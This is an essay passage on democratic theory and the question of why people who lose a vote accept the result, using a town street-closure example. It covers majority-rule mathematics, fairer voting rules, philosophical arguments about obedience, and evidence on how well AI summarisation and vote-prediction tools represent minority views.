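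Przeworski gives a reason to doubt that protection can completely replace alternation. If both sides know roughly who would win a fight, they could agree on a fixed division that reflects their strength and do without elections. He thinks this would fail because no agreement can cover every situation. The side that permanently controls the remaining cases can use that control to weaken its opponent until it no longer needs to honour the agreement. A guaranteed 5 is worth less than 5 if the losers can't enforce the guarantee. Shopkeepers who depend on a delivery exemption have the same worry if the council can withdraw it next year.

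The historical record broadly fits the theory. Przeworski found that democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but not more often than once every two. Wealth mattered much more. When he wrote, no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina's in 1976 ($6,055 in 1985 dollars). In an interview with Gultasli, *Professor Przeworski*, he said that Thailand has been the only exception since, at a slightly higher income. *Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski 2005) argues that people in developed societies have too much at stake to turn against democracy. These are correlations, and countries where a single party dominates probably differ from others in many ways.

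Przeworski's account explains compliance, which is only part of what people mean by consent. He is not persuaded that voting creates an obligation to respect the result, and says he knows of no evidence that taking part makes people comply. In his view, a vote works partly by showing each side how many opponents it would face in a fight. A loser who complies for that reason is much like a driver who obeys the speed limit because of a camera. But the prospect of winning later can also support a moral reason to comply, because people who will want their opponents to accept defeat next time have some reason, in fairness, to accept it now.

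### When majorities shift

The political scientist Douglas Rae argued that people can expect to win more often under majority rule than under any other decision rule, if nobody knows in advance which side they will be on. Taylor (1969) proved this mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

Suppose five voters decide by majority rule, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, regardless of how the others vote. A voter wins if at least two of the other four agree with them. This happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely ways those four can vote, so the chance of winning is 11/16, or about 69%. The chance would fall to 10/16 if a proposal needed four votes to pass, and to 17/32, or about 53%, if it needed all five. Stricter rules raise the chance of winning for people who want to keep things as they are, but lower it by a larger amount for people who want change.

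The advantage shrinks as the group grows. In a town of 10,001 voters, each again equally likely to take either side, a voter wins about 50.4% of the time. That is still far above the 21% chance of winning that would keep the losers in the earlier example from resisting.

All of this depends on people voting independently. Suppose the town has two blocs, of 6,000 and 4,000, and that members of each bloc always vote together. The larger bloc then wins every vote. The average resident wins 60% of the time, which is more than before, but p is one for the 6,000 and zero for the 4,000, who are a persistent minority. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, find that when preferences are correlated, another rule that gives nobody a reason to vote dishonestly can be better for everyone than majority rule, judged before people know which side they will favour or how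 strongly.

Most places fall between the coin tosses and the blocs. People who agree on one issue may disagree on the next, a pattern the political scientist Nicholas Miller calls crosscutting preferences. In *Pluralism and Social Choice*, Miller (1983) argued that this pattern makes majorities unstable, which may make the political system more stable.

Part of the argument is that crosscutting spreads losses around. Miller restates his case in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992) and shows that if people count how many issues went their way, the average count depends only on the size of the majorities. Crosscutting leaves that average unchanged but makes people's counts more equal. Suppose the town votes on ten issues and each one splits 60/40. If people's views on different issues are unrelated, about one resident in 10,000 will lose all ten votes, compared with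 4,000 in 10,000 if the town consists of two blocs.

The other part is about deals. Suppose the town council has three parties of equal size and is considering the street closure and a new swimming pool.

- The Greens want both.
- The Traders want the pool but not the closure, and care more about the street.
- The Savers want the closure but not the pool, and care more about the pool.

If the council votes on each proposal separately, both pass by two parties to one. But the Traders and the Savers would each rather pass neither than both, so they can agree to block the two proposals together. The Greens can then offer the Savers the closure without the pool, which both parties prefer to passing neither. That is the worst result for the Traders, who can join the Greens in adding the pool, so that both proposals pass again.

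Theorists call this a cycle, and many see it as a defect of majority rule, since the final policy depends on when the voting stops. Miller sees it as an advantage because no winning coalition is safe, so the current losers have a reason to keep "playing the game". He also proves that when a cycle occurs, no voter is on the losing side of every possible comparison between policies.

Crosscutting alone doesn't guarantee this kind of instability. With two issues, a cycle like the council's also requires most of the people in the majority on one issue and the minority on the other to care more about the issue they are losing. Miller concedes that spreading satisfaction evenly may not bring stability unless people are reasonably satisfied to begin with. The deals also require a setting where people can trade one proposal for another, as parties on a council can. This isn't possible when 10,000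 people vote on a single question in a referendum.

### When most people lose most of the time

Even without fixed blocs, a series of majority votes can leave most people dissatisfied. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed this out in 1976. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five voters and three issues, which could be these:

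| Voter | Close the street | Build the pool | Raise parking fees | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Each proposal passes by three votes to two, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three issues. If the five voters had to approve or reject all three policies as a package, and voted according to how many parts they liked, the package would fail by three votes to two. A package of the three opposite policies would win.

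In *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, Wagner (1983) showed that the paradox can't happen if the winning sides average at least three-quarters of the vote across the issues. In the example they average 60%. The risk therefore comes from close votes on many separate questions, which a town is likely to get if it puts every contested question to its residents.

Bundling can help the majority, but it may hurt someone else. Suppose the council closes the street and builds the pool but leaves parking fees alone. Voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 each get two of the three things they want, while voter 3 gets nothing, so the package would pass by four votes to one. To treat voter 3 fairly, the council would have to take this defeat into account in later decisions, which ordinary majority rule does not do.

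People also differ in how much they care about each issue. Voter 1 might be content to win the vote on closing the street and lose the other two. Baharav and colleagues extend Wagner's condition to cover such differences by weighting the issues. To apply the extended condition, a council would need to know the weights, which a yes-or-no ballot doesn't collect.

### Evidence on losing again and again

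If the hope of winning later sustains consent, repeated defeat should weaken it. Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, tested this on 2,146 people in Ireland in early 2019. Participants voted in three hypothetical referendums on live issues in Irish politics: shortening the wait for a divorce, lowering the voting age, and removing from the constitution an article about women's life within the home. After each vote, the researchers told participants whether the majority had agreed with them. The results were assigned at random, so the people who lost three times were otherwise much like those who won.

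With each loss, people became less willing to accept the decision and saw the procedure as less legitimate. After three losses in a row, they also saw the whole political system as less legitimate. The results suggest they came to see the procedure as unfair, even though winners and losers had gone through the same one. They were partly right, because the announced majorities weren't real, but they had no evidence of that. Kern and colleagues think people protect their self-esteem by blaming the process for a run of defeats. A less defensive explanation might be that losers treat three losses in a row as weak evidence that they are in a permanent minority.

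Three imaginary defeats in one questionnaire are a mild version of what a persistent minority goes through. Kern and colleagues say they weren't trying to capture systematic exclusion from power. Real political losses would affect people's lives, which might make the reaction stronger, but people would also have years between votes to get over them.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Kern and colleagues cite several studies in which people who lost two elections were less satisfied with democracy than people who lost one. *Satisfaction with Democracy and the Winner/Loser Debate*, which covers 31 countries, finds that past wins and losses make only a marginal difference and that the ideological distance between voters and the government also matters. Surveys can't assign defeats at random, and people who keep voting for losing parties may have been unhappy with the system all along. Kern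 and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which American students discussed and voted on three issues over four weeks. Losing did not reduce the students' satisfaction with the results or their commitment to them. That study did not assign losses at random either.

Losers' chances of winning later also differ between elections and referendums. A party that loses an election can usually try again within a few years. A referendum tends to take its issue off the agenda, as Kern and colleagues note, so the losers may stay losers indefinitely. The town's drivers may have a good chance of winning some future vote but very little chance of reopening the street, and winning a vote on the swimming pool will console them only if they care about it.

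### When a model casts the votes

Polis and the Habermas Machine ask people for their views in every new consultation. Residents who have changed their minds can say so, and opponents who have persuaded their neighbours will see the results change. Such systems may improve the losers' prospects, because a council could repeat an online consultation every year at much lower cost than a referendum, though it might not choose to.

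Using predicted preferences puts the losers' chance of winning later at greater risk. Suppose the town stops holding referendums and has a model vote for each resident, using a stored profile of their views. The street closure wins by 6,000 to 4,000. In a referendum, its opponents could reverse that by persuading 1,001 supporters. Now they also have to get those supporters to update their profiles. If only one in ten people who change their minds does so, opponents could persuade all 6,000 supporters, leaving no resident in favor of the closure, and it would still win by 5,400 to 4,600 because only 600 ballots would change.

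The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one, though few Habermolt users had revised the opinions their agents submitted. A town could reduce the problem by making profiles expire or by asking residents to confirm them before every vote, though the second option would be close to holding a referendum.

A model can also make the town look more divided than it is. Suppose 6,000 residents support one party and 4,000 support another. A proposal is favoured by 70% of the first group and 45% of the second, so it has 4,200 + 1,800 = 6,000 supporters. A model that uses only party to predict votes, and gives each person the most likely answer for their party, would cast 6,000 votes in favour and 4,000 against. The total is right, but the votes of 3,600 people are wrong. If the same thing happens on every issue, the records will show a persistent minority of 4,000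 who always lose, when on each issue 1,800 of them got what they wanted. Politicians who looked at these records could easily miss the people in the other party who might be willing to make a deal with them.

In some places, voters really do form stable blocs. Przeworski told Gultasli that the share of voters willing to switch parties is now almost zero. A model that predicted the same votes year after year might be accurate, and it would be unfair to blame it for the divisions it recorded. Still, Przeworski called elections a "siren song" because they revive people's hope that they will win next time. That hope depends on a campaign that could change the result. If the model derives its ballots from profiles that everyone filled in last year, the losers already know how the next vote will go and have nobody to persuade before it.

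Predicted votes also lack some of the information that Przeworski thinks real votes provide. A high turnout against the closure shows the council that many people care enough to act. A model's estimate that 4,000 residents would vote against it if asked includes people who would not have bothered to vote, let alone protest. The council could therefore overestimate the resistance, or miss a small group that is furious.

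### Giving losers a guaranteed share

Software makes it practical to use voting rules that take past defeats into account. Computer scientists call this perpetual voting. The same group makes a series of decisions, and the votes of people who lost earlier rounds count for more in later ones.

One way of doing it is to give every voter a point before each vote. The option whose supporters hold the most points wins, and those supporters then pay for their victory with points equal to the number of voters, sharing the cost equally. Balances can go below zero. Suppose 100 residents form two blocs, of 60 and 40, that disagree about everything. Their total points before each vote would be as follows:

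| Vote | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | Larger |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | Smaller |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | Larger |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | Smaller |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | Larger |

After the first vote, the larger bloc gives up 100 points and drops to −40. Before the second vote, it receives 60 more and rises to 20, while the smaller bloc receives 40 and rises from 40 to 80. After five votes, both blocs are back at zero and the pattern repeats. The smaller bloc wins two of every five votes, in proportion to its size, whereas it would win none under majority rule. In the earlier formula, this raises its p from 0 to 0.4, which is enough to make complying worthwhile.

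The larger bloc may be harder to satisfy. In two of every five votes, 60 people have to accept a decision that only 40 wanted. With the earlier values of w and l, a member of the larger bloc who has just lost can expect 2 + 9 × 6.8 = 63.2 from continuing under this rule, and 2 + 9 × 10 = 92 from a return to majority rule, under which their bloc would win every later vote. If a simple majority can change the voting rule, the larger bloc has a strong incentive to restore majority rule, and the smaller bloc's guarantee depends on whatever prevents it from doing so.

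Decisions also differ in importance. An unscrupulous council could let the minority use up its points winning a vote on the colour of the benches just before the vote on the street. Storable votes deal with part of this problem. Baharav and colleagues describe them as letting people hold back a vote in one election and use it in a later one that matters more to them. Someone with little interest in benches could then save their vote for the street, if they knew that the street vote was coming.

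Perpetual voting requires a record of how each person voted, or at least of whether they won. Secret ballots are designed to prevent anyone from keeping such a record. AI platforms that store a profile for each user already have one, so they can run perpetual voting more easily, but their users have more reason to worry about who can see the record.

When a vote decides how to spend a budget, losers can get some of the money without waiting for another round. Most cities that let residents vote on local projects fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The Method of Equal Shares instead divides the budget equally among the voters, and a project wins only if its supporters can pay for it out of their shares.

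Suppose ten voters decide how to spend 100 units. Projects A and B cost 50 each, and the same six people support both. Project C costs 40, and the other four people support it. The usual method funds A and B, which have six votes each, and the four get nothing. Equal Shares gives each voter control of 10 units. A and B tie because they have the same cost and the same supporters. Suppose the tie-break picks A. Its six supporters pay about 8.3 each, which leaves them with 10 units between them, too little for B. The four supporters of C pay 10 each and get their project, and 10 units remain unspent.

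At each step, the general rule chooses the affordable project that costs its supporters least for the benefit they get. Supporters split the cost evenly unless some have run short, in which case the others pay more. The guarantee has limits. If C had cost 41 units, its supporters couldn't have afforded it. If each of the four had backed a different project and couldn't pay for it alone, their equal shares would have bought nothing.

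Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, compared the two methods using ballots from seven Polish cities, including Warsaw, Krakow and Wroclaw. They concluded that Equal Shares would have produced considerably fairer results. Their criteria included how many voters got none of the projects they had supported and how evenly voters influenced the spending.

In its basic form, however, the method used on average only 32% of the budget when all of a city's projects competed together, and 50% when each district voted separately. One fix is to repeat the calculation, pretending each time that voters have slightly more money, until the chosen projects use as much of the real budget as possible. This raised the figures to 98% and 88%. The simulations reused ballots cast under the old rules, and people might vote differently if they knew their share of the budget would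 go to projects they voted for.

Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland both used the Method of Equal Shares for budgeting votes in 2023, though the usual method remains far more common. Equal Shares only works when there are several things to buy. The main street is either open or closed to cars on a given day, so the 4,000 can't get a 40% share unless, perhaps, it is open on some days of the week. For decisions like that, a guaranteed share has to come from winning other votes.

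Combining such guarantees with predicted preferences would create a new way to lose. A resident might oppose the closure while the model predicts from her profile that she supports it. If the closure passed under perpetual voting, the software would record a win for her and deduct points from her balance. She would then have less influence over the next vote, despite having lost this one.

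## An equal say as a reason to accept defeat

Even a driver who never expects to win a vote again may think she should accept the street closure, because the town let everyone vote, each vote counted once, and her side had fewer. On this view, having an equal say obliges the losers to accept the result, whatever their chances of winning later. The philosopher Richard Wollheim pointed out in 1962 that a loser who thinks this way seems to contradict herself.

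### Wollheim's paradox

In 1962, Wollheim pictured democracy as a machine. Citizens feed their choices into it at fixed intervals, and it combines them into a choice of its own, which the government carries out. He asked why people whose own choice differs from the machine's should "feel any obligation to accept it" (quoted in Futility Closet's *By the People*, 2025). His metaphor describes an AI aggregation system almost literally.

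González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, sets out the problem as four statements. For a driver who voted to keep the main street open, they would be:

1. The street ought to stay open.
2. The policy that the majority chooses ought to be enacted.
3. The majority chose to close the street.
4. The street ought to be closed.

The driver believes the first statement because she thinks it is the best policy, and the second because she is a democrat. The third is a fact. Together, the second and third imply the fourth, which contradicts the first. If every democrat who loses a vote is in this position, democracy seems to require its supporters to believe contradictory things.

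One solution is for the driver to drop her opposition once the votes are counted. That would mean she wanted the street open only if most people agreed with her. González-Ricoy compares such a voter to Mary, who distrusts her own taste and votes in restaurants for whatever she thinks her friends will order. This works as long as her friends know what they want. If they all vote as Mary does, each vote depends on the others and nothing determines the result. The solution also doesn't describe most of the 4,000 drivers, who still think the closure is a mistake.

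Another way to escape the paradox is to treat majority rule as merely a useful tool. The driver then obeys because she fears a fine or thinks that general respect for the law has good effects, and she would reopen the street herself if she had the power. González-Ricoy objects that this avoids the paradox instead of solving it, because the paradox concerns people who sincerely believe that the majority's policy ought to be enacted. Such people do seem to exist. After the Egyptian army deposed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, one demonstrator in Cairo said the protests had nothing to do with Morsi and were about the coup, the polls and democracy. A person who disliked Morsi's policies could have marched to defend the election result.

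González-Ricoy's own solution is to keep all four statements and treat the first and last as answers to different questions, as *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* also does. "The street ought to stay open" is the driver's view of which policy is best. "The street ought to be closed" is her view of what the town should do when its residents disagree and need a single policy. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron phrases the second question as "What are we to do, given that we disagree?" People answer both questions all the time, for example when they go along to a film they argued against.

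This shows that the driver's beliefs are consistent, but it doesn't show that she should accept majority rule. As González-Ricoy points out, the same reasoning works if the second statement says that the Pope, a panel of experts or a lottery should choose the policy. It would also work if the statement said that an AI system should choose. The driver needs a reason to accept majority rule in particular.

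### Why the majority's choice might bind everyone else

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought losers should accept a vote because the majority knows better. In his view, a properly conducted vote reveals the general will, the will of the community as a whole. If the other side wins, he wrote, this "proves merely that I was in error", a passage that David Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* uses as an epigraph. Modern defenders of this idea often rely on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has a correct answer, that each voter is more likely than not to find it, and that people vote sincerely and independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 51% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 58% of the time, and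 a majority of 10,000 voters about 98% of the time.

If the theorem applied to the street closure, it would support too strong a conclusion: a driver who lost the vote would have to change her mind as well as obey. Suppose she starts out thinking that either side is equally likely to be right. On Condorcet's assumptions, with each voter having a 51% chance of being right, the odds that the winning side is right are (0.51/0.49)ᵐ to one, where m is its margin of victory in votes. With a margin of 2,000, the odds are more than 10³⁴ to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* notes that expecting losers to change their minds threatens the idea of a loyal opposition, and that scientists in a minority don't usually conclude they are wrong just because most of their colleagues disagree.

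The assumptions are also doubtful. Residents talk to each other and read the same local paper, so 6,000 votes are far from 6,000 independent judgments. If each voter were right only 49% of the time, a majority of 10,000 voters would be right only about 2% of the time. If the closure is only a trade-off between drivers' convenience and pedestrians' comfort, there may be no correct answer.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen defended majority rule on the basis of freedom, without assuming that anyone is right. He argued that people are free under a law if they agree with it, but a society can almost never please everyone. If changing a rule required unanimity, a single person could keep everybody else under a rule they rejected. Majority rule leaves as few people as possible at odds with the law. Closing the street puts 4,000 residents under a rule they oppose, compared with 6,000 if it stayed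 open.

That is a good reason for a town to adopt majority rule, but less obviously a reason for each of the 4,000 to obey, because the freedom the town gives up is theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a major difficulty for arguments from liberty, which seem to lead to unanimity as the only rule under which everyone governs themselves.

Waldron bases his argument on respect. People disagree in good faith about what is just, but they must live under the same laws. Giving each person's view equal weight treats those on the other side as people who have thought about the question, without pretending that the disagreement is over. Peter Singer similarly argued in 1973 that anyone who insists on their own policy is in effect claiming to be a dictator, and that a vote is a fair compromise because everyone gives up the same claim. On this view, a driver who slips past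 the barrier would be taking back the claim she had given up.

Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, argues that this is unfair to the driver, who may ignore the barrier because she thinks the closure is unjust. Her reason is then the injustice, not her belief in it, and she can admit that she has no reason to disobey if she is mistaken. So she need not be claiming that her judgment counts for more than her neighbours'. Another difficulty is that people disagree about procedures as well as policies. Estlund points out that Waldron regards every position on fairness and legitimacy as open to reasonable disagreement, which would include the position that fair majority votes have authority.

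The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases the duty to obey on what he calls public equality, which he summarises in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano 2011). In his view, a society should advance everyone's interests equally, but people disagree about what this requires and are biased judges of one another's interests. They can't tell from the policies alone whether they are being treated equally, but they can see that they have the same vote as everyone else. Someone who disobeys the result claims a greater right than other people to settle the matter, and so publicly treats them as inferiors.

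The same principle limits what a majority may do. Christiano thinks a decision has no authority if it clearly violates basic democratic or liberal rights, even in a small way, such as by barring one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. His argument applies most clearly where people have roughly equal stakes. A shopkeeper who might go bankrupt because of the closure could object that the stakes are unequal. Christiano could reply that he means people's stakes in how the whole society develops, which may be fairly equal even when their stakes in one street are not.

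Viehoff thinks Christiano shows why democratic institutions are valuable but not why people must obey them. He argues instead that obeying a decision made on equal terms lets people live together without using their advantages in power against each other. This argument requires that nobody has more say than anyone else, not that each person has some say. Viehoff accepts that it may therefore extend to coin flips, the starting point of Estlund's objection to fairness.

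### May's theorem and the fair coin

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Suppose each voter's choice is +1 for closing the street, −1 for keeping it open or 0 for abstaining, and the rule turns these into a result of +1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. The conditions are:

- Decisiveness: the rule gives exactly one of the three results for every possible set of votes.
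- Anonymity: the result stays the same if any two people swap votes.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied, and one person moves towards it while nobody else changes, that option wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, reversing every vote leaves them unchanged, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires that reversing every vote reverses the result, so the result must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one extra vote for closure breaks the tie in its favor, and any further votes keep closure ahead. By neutrality, the same holds for the other side.

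Anonymity and neutrality are the fairness conditions. Anonymity means that a rule treats all voters alike, and neutrality means that it treats all options alike. A rule that required 60% support to close the street would violate neutrality because it would favour keeping the street open.

Estlund objects that fairness can't explain why people should obey a vote. He thinks that nothing could be fairer than flipping a coin when people disagree about two options, yet a coin flip would give the losers no strong moral reason to obey. The objection extends to the two fairness conditions in May's theorem, anonymity and neutrality. A rule that declares a tie however people vote and leaves the choice to a coin satisfies both, as well as decisiveness, and fails only positive responsiveness. The fairness conditions are therefore compatible with ignoring what everybody wants.

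Estlund argues that adding a debate doesn't solve the problem, because a town could hear all the arguments, pick at random among the options that had any support, and still be fair. He concludes that democratic decisions should come from a fair procedure that is better than chance at finding the right answer, and that every reasonable citizen should be able to accept the grounds for believing it is. Losers have to accept less on this view than under Condorcet's theorem. A driver can believe that referendums usually beat a coin flip and still think that this one went wrong.

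Another reply doesn't depend on any claim about who is right. A vote lets each person's opinion affect the outcome and tends to select what most people think best. A coin gives everyone equal influence only in the sense that no one has any, so it doesn't give them an equal say. This seems a good answer to Estlund, though it is awkward for Viehoff, whose argument depends only on the equality.

However, majority rule isn't the only way to give people equal influence. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders, 2010) describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides the result. Each voter has the same chance of deciding, and an option's chance of winning is its share of the vote. The street closure would have a 60% chance of passing. May's theorem excludes lottery voting only because the theorem requires the votes alone to determine the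 result.

If the town consisted of two blocs that disagreed about everything, the 4,000 could expect to win four votes in ten under lottery voting instead of none. But the average resident would get their way 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) instead of 60%. Saunders thinks the choice between lottery voting and majority rule depends on circumstances, such as whether there is a permanent minority.

A persistent minority is a hard case for majority rule because May's conditions apply to one vote at a time. Anonymity rules out methods such as perpetual voting, which give extra weight to people who lost last time. A group can therefore have an equal say in every vote and never get its way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives indigenous peoples within developed societies as an example, and adds that being a persistent minority can be oppressive even when the majority means well.

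Christiano argues that a persistent minority's position violates public equality, which undermines the authority that democratic decisions have over its members. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, goes further and argues that majority rule itself conflicts with political equality, because belonging to the larger group is a form of power. A defender of majority rule can answer that each member of the minority had the same vote as everyone else. That is a reasonable answer to someone who has lost once, but it is much less convincing to someone who has lost thirty times in a row to the same people.

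### What an equal say requires of an AI system

On a paper ballot, voters make their own mark and the clerk only counts it. An AI system that gathers opinions in people's own words does more than count them, so it can treat people unequally in more ways. Equal access means everyone can submit their view on the same terms. Equal weight means the formula counts each recorded view the same. Equal fidelity means what the system records or reports is equally accurate for everyone.

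AI could make access more equal if, as Sharoff hopes, it helps people write in the way officials expect. But models may be better at expressing some views than others. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed US federal regulations and asked language models to comment on such proposals too. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched what real people had written. For most models, the overlap was highest with government bodies, at up to 68% of their claims, and lowest with labour unions, at as little as 26%. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not remove the difference.

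A union member who tells a model exactly what to write may still get a comment that faithfully states their view. The risk of distortion is greater when someone asks a model what is wrong with a proposal, or when an agency uses one to predict how the public will react.

Equal weight is easier to examine because it is a property of the formula. The Habermas Machine's simulated elections count every predicted ranking equally. The consensus score in Polis fails May's anonymity condition because a vote counts for more in a small group than in a large one. This weighting protects minorities, but whether it makes residents' say more or less equal depends on whether equality applies to each vote or to people's influence over time.

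A system can provide equal access and equal weight and still produce the wrong winner. Suppose 5,100 residents write to oppose the closure and 4,900 write to support it. A model classifies 98% of the supporters correctly but only 90% of the opponents, perhaps because the opponents use more sarcasm. It records 5,312 people in favour (4,802 supporters and 510 misclassified opponents) and 4,688 against. The larger side loses even though every resident took part and the software counted each record once.

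Similar differences already occur in speech recognition. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) studies VoicesView, a tool that transcribes and summarises what residents say at council meetings. The researchers warn that earlier work found substantially higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers, and that speech recognition can insert words nobody said, especially in recordings with long stretches without speech. They removed segments without voices before transcription, which helps with the inserted words, and linked each summary to the video so that users could check it. But a resident whose words were transcribed wrongly still depends on somebody watching the video.

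### How well models represent minority opinions

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of how faithfully summaries represent people's opinions, reported in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. They asked 3,000 people in the United States for their opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. Some questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and others were open, such as how to change tipping. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, then each wrote their own opinion on the question, rated the summary from 1 to 5 and compared it with another. They judged how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

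Human ratings for every model would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a small model to predict them. They used it to score summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated only moderately with the human ratings, at about 0.48, but the correlation for the best general-purpose language model was about 0.20.

To study minority opinions, Zhu and colleagues collected another 1,000 opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country, and 1,000 more on how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who said yes as the minority. Every model's summaries represented this minority less well than they represented participants who said no or weren't sure. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs but only about 0.02 on AI.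 Given how the researchers converted the ratings, 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the original five-point scale.

People can be wrong about whether most others disagree with them, so the researchers also used a definition that didn't rely on how people described themselves. They converted the opinions on all ten questions into numbers and treated those unusually far from the rest as minority opinions. The average gap was 0.036, or about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. For random groups of the same size, it was 0.001. The gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, so choosing a different model would have made little difference.

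These results are good evidence that summaries represent unusual opinions less well, but they don't establish how much of the gap is unfair. Any short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave things out, and most people would expect it to give more words to a view that 600 people share than to one that six people share. Equal fidelity only requires a summary to state a rare view as accurately as a common one, even if it gives the rare view only half a sentence. But the scores don't distinguish a view that the summary mentions briefly from one that it distorts or omits. The scoring model may also contribute to the gap, because it learned from ratings by people who mostly held common opinions.

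The researchers' own test doesn't support another warning in the study's abstract, that the order of the opinions can bias a summary. Enríquez and colleagues repeat this claim. The researchers checked whether opinions near the beginning or end of the input scored better in summaries by two models, GPT-5-mini and a version of Qwen3. The scores varied with no consistent pattern, and the researchers concluded that position was not a major source of bias in their setting.

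Zhu and colleagues suggest training models with fairness constraints or giving some opinions more weight, but they didn't test either. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a model works out how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. The method can improve coverage of minority opinions in larger models but is less reliable in smaller ones, which may count poorly.

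The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on models released in 2026. Newer models may well do better, but the gap was similar in all 18 models despite large differences in size, so greater general ability may not close it.

### Whether people do better

Replacing a model with a human note-taker would not guarantee that everyone's views are recorded equally accurately. An official may remember only the vivid letters, or favor the answer they know the minister wants. Losers should therefore ask whether AI makes their representation less equal than it would otherwise have been.

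Spangher and colleagues studied how US agencies respond to public comments and could link only about 18% of comments to a response. After they grouped near-identical comments, which often come from organised campaigns, the share of groups with a response ranged from 27% to 87% depending on the agency. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. A commenter's chance of an answer therefore varies a great deal, but these figures don't show that officials are biased. US law requires agencies to respond only to significant comments, and the researchers matched comments with responses using language models, which will have missed some matches.

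Direct comparisons between people and AI are rare. The Habermas Machine included the minority's view about as well as amateur mediators did, but the mediators worked with only a handful of opinions, unlike an official. The Scottish test of Consult treated the human reviewers as correct, so it could not detect mistakes they shared with the software. Zhu and colleagues had no human-written summaries to compare with the AI's.

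In a better test, officials and models would each summarise the same 1,000 opinions, and the contributors would rate both summaries without knowing which was which. Until somebody runs this test, critics can fairly say that models under-represent minorities, but not that models do so more than the officials they would replace.

### Counting people without asking them

Even if a system predicted everyone's preferences perfectly, people might still lack a say. González-Ricoy imagines that you win a hiking weekend for a group of friends and phone everyone except Julie, who detests hiking. She would have said no, but she is offended when she finds out, because you assumed what she wanted instead of asking her. González-Ricoy thinks she has a point, and that you treated her paternalistically even though you got her preference right.

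Suppose a model casts a ballot for each of the town's 10,000 voters and predicts every vote correctly. Kelsen's argument still holds, since the result leaves just as few people living under a rule they oppose. Condorcet's would hold too, but only because the predictions are perfect. A real model's mistakes would tend to go in the same direction, and 10,000 ballots from one model might contain much less independent judgment than 10,000 from people.

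Waldron's and Christiano's arguments apply less well. The town doesn't respect residents' judgment if it never asks them to use it, and people can't see that they are being treated as equals if they see only a total. Viehoff's argument might still apply, because nobody has more say than anyone else, but only if whoever runs the model has no extra influence over the result.

People who choose an agent to vote for them, as users of the Habermolt platform do, are in a better position than Julie, more like someone who has told her friends never to invite her hiking. But a standing instruction covers only what a person had in mind when she gave it. A resident who told her agent last year that she cares about clean air may never have considered whether she would give up driving to the pharmacy for it.

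## When people who lose a vote accept the result

Arguments about an equal say concern whether losers have good reason to accept a result, while surveys and experiments test whether they do accept it. Election research mostly measures people's satisfaction, and experiments on policy decisions mostly measure whether people say they accept a decision. Hardly any of this work observes what people do afterwards, so a resident who defends the referendum but slips past the barrier would count as having consented.

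### Losing an election

The winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy has almost doubled in 30 years, from 5.5 to 10.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. *The development of the winner-loser gap* (Dawson, 2026) combined 1.24 million survey responses collected in 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024. Dawson put the answers on a common scale, estimated the gap for each year while adjusting for country, age, gender and education, and fitted a line through the yearly estimates. Winners' satisfaction barely changed, while losers became less satisfied and increasingly resembled people who had not voted. The trend does not mean that particular individuals grew more bitter, because each survey questioned new people and many people who lose one election win the next.

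Countries varied widely around the average. In the United Kingdom, the gap grew because losers became much less satisfied while winners stayed about the same. In Poland, it grew by a similar amount because winners became more satisfied. In the United States, satisfaction fell on both sides, slightly more among winners, so the gap shrank a little.

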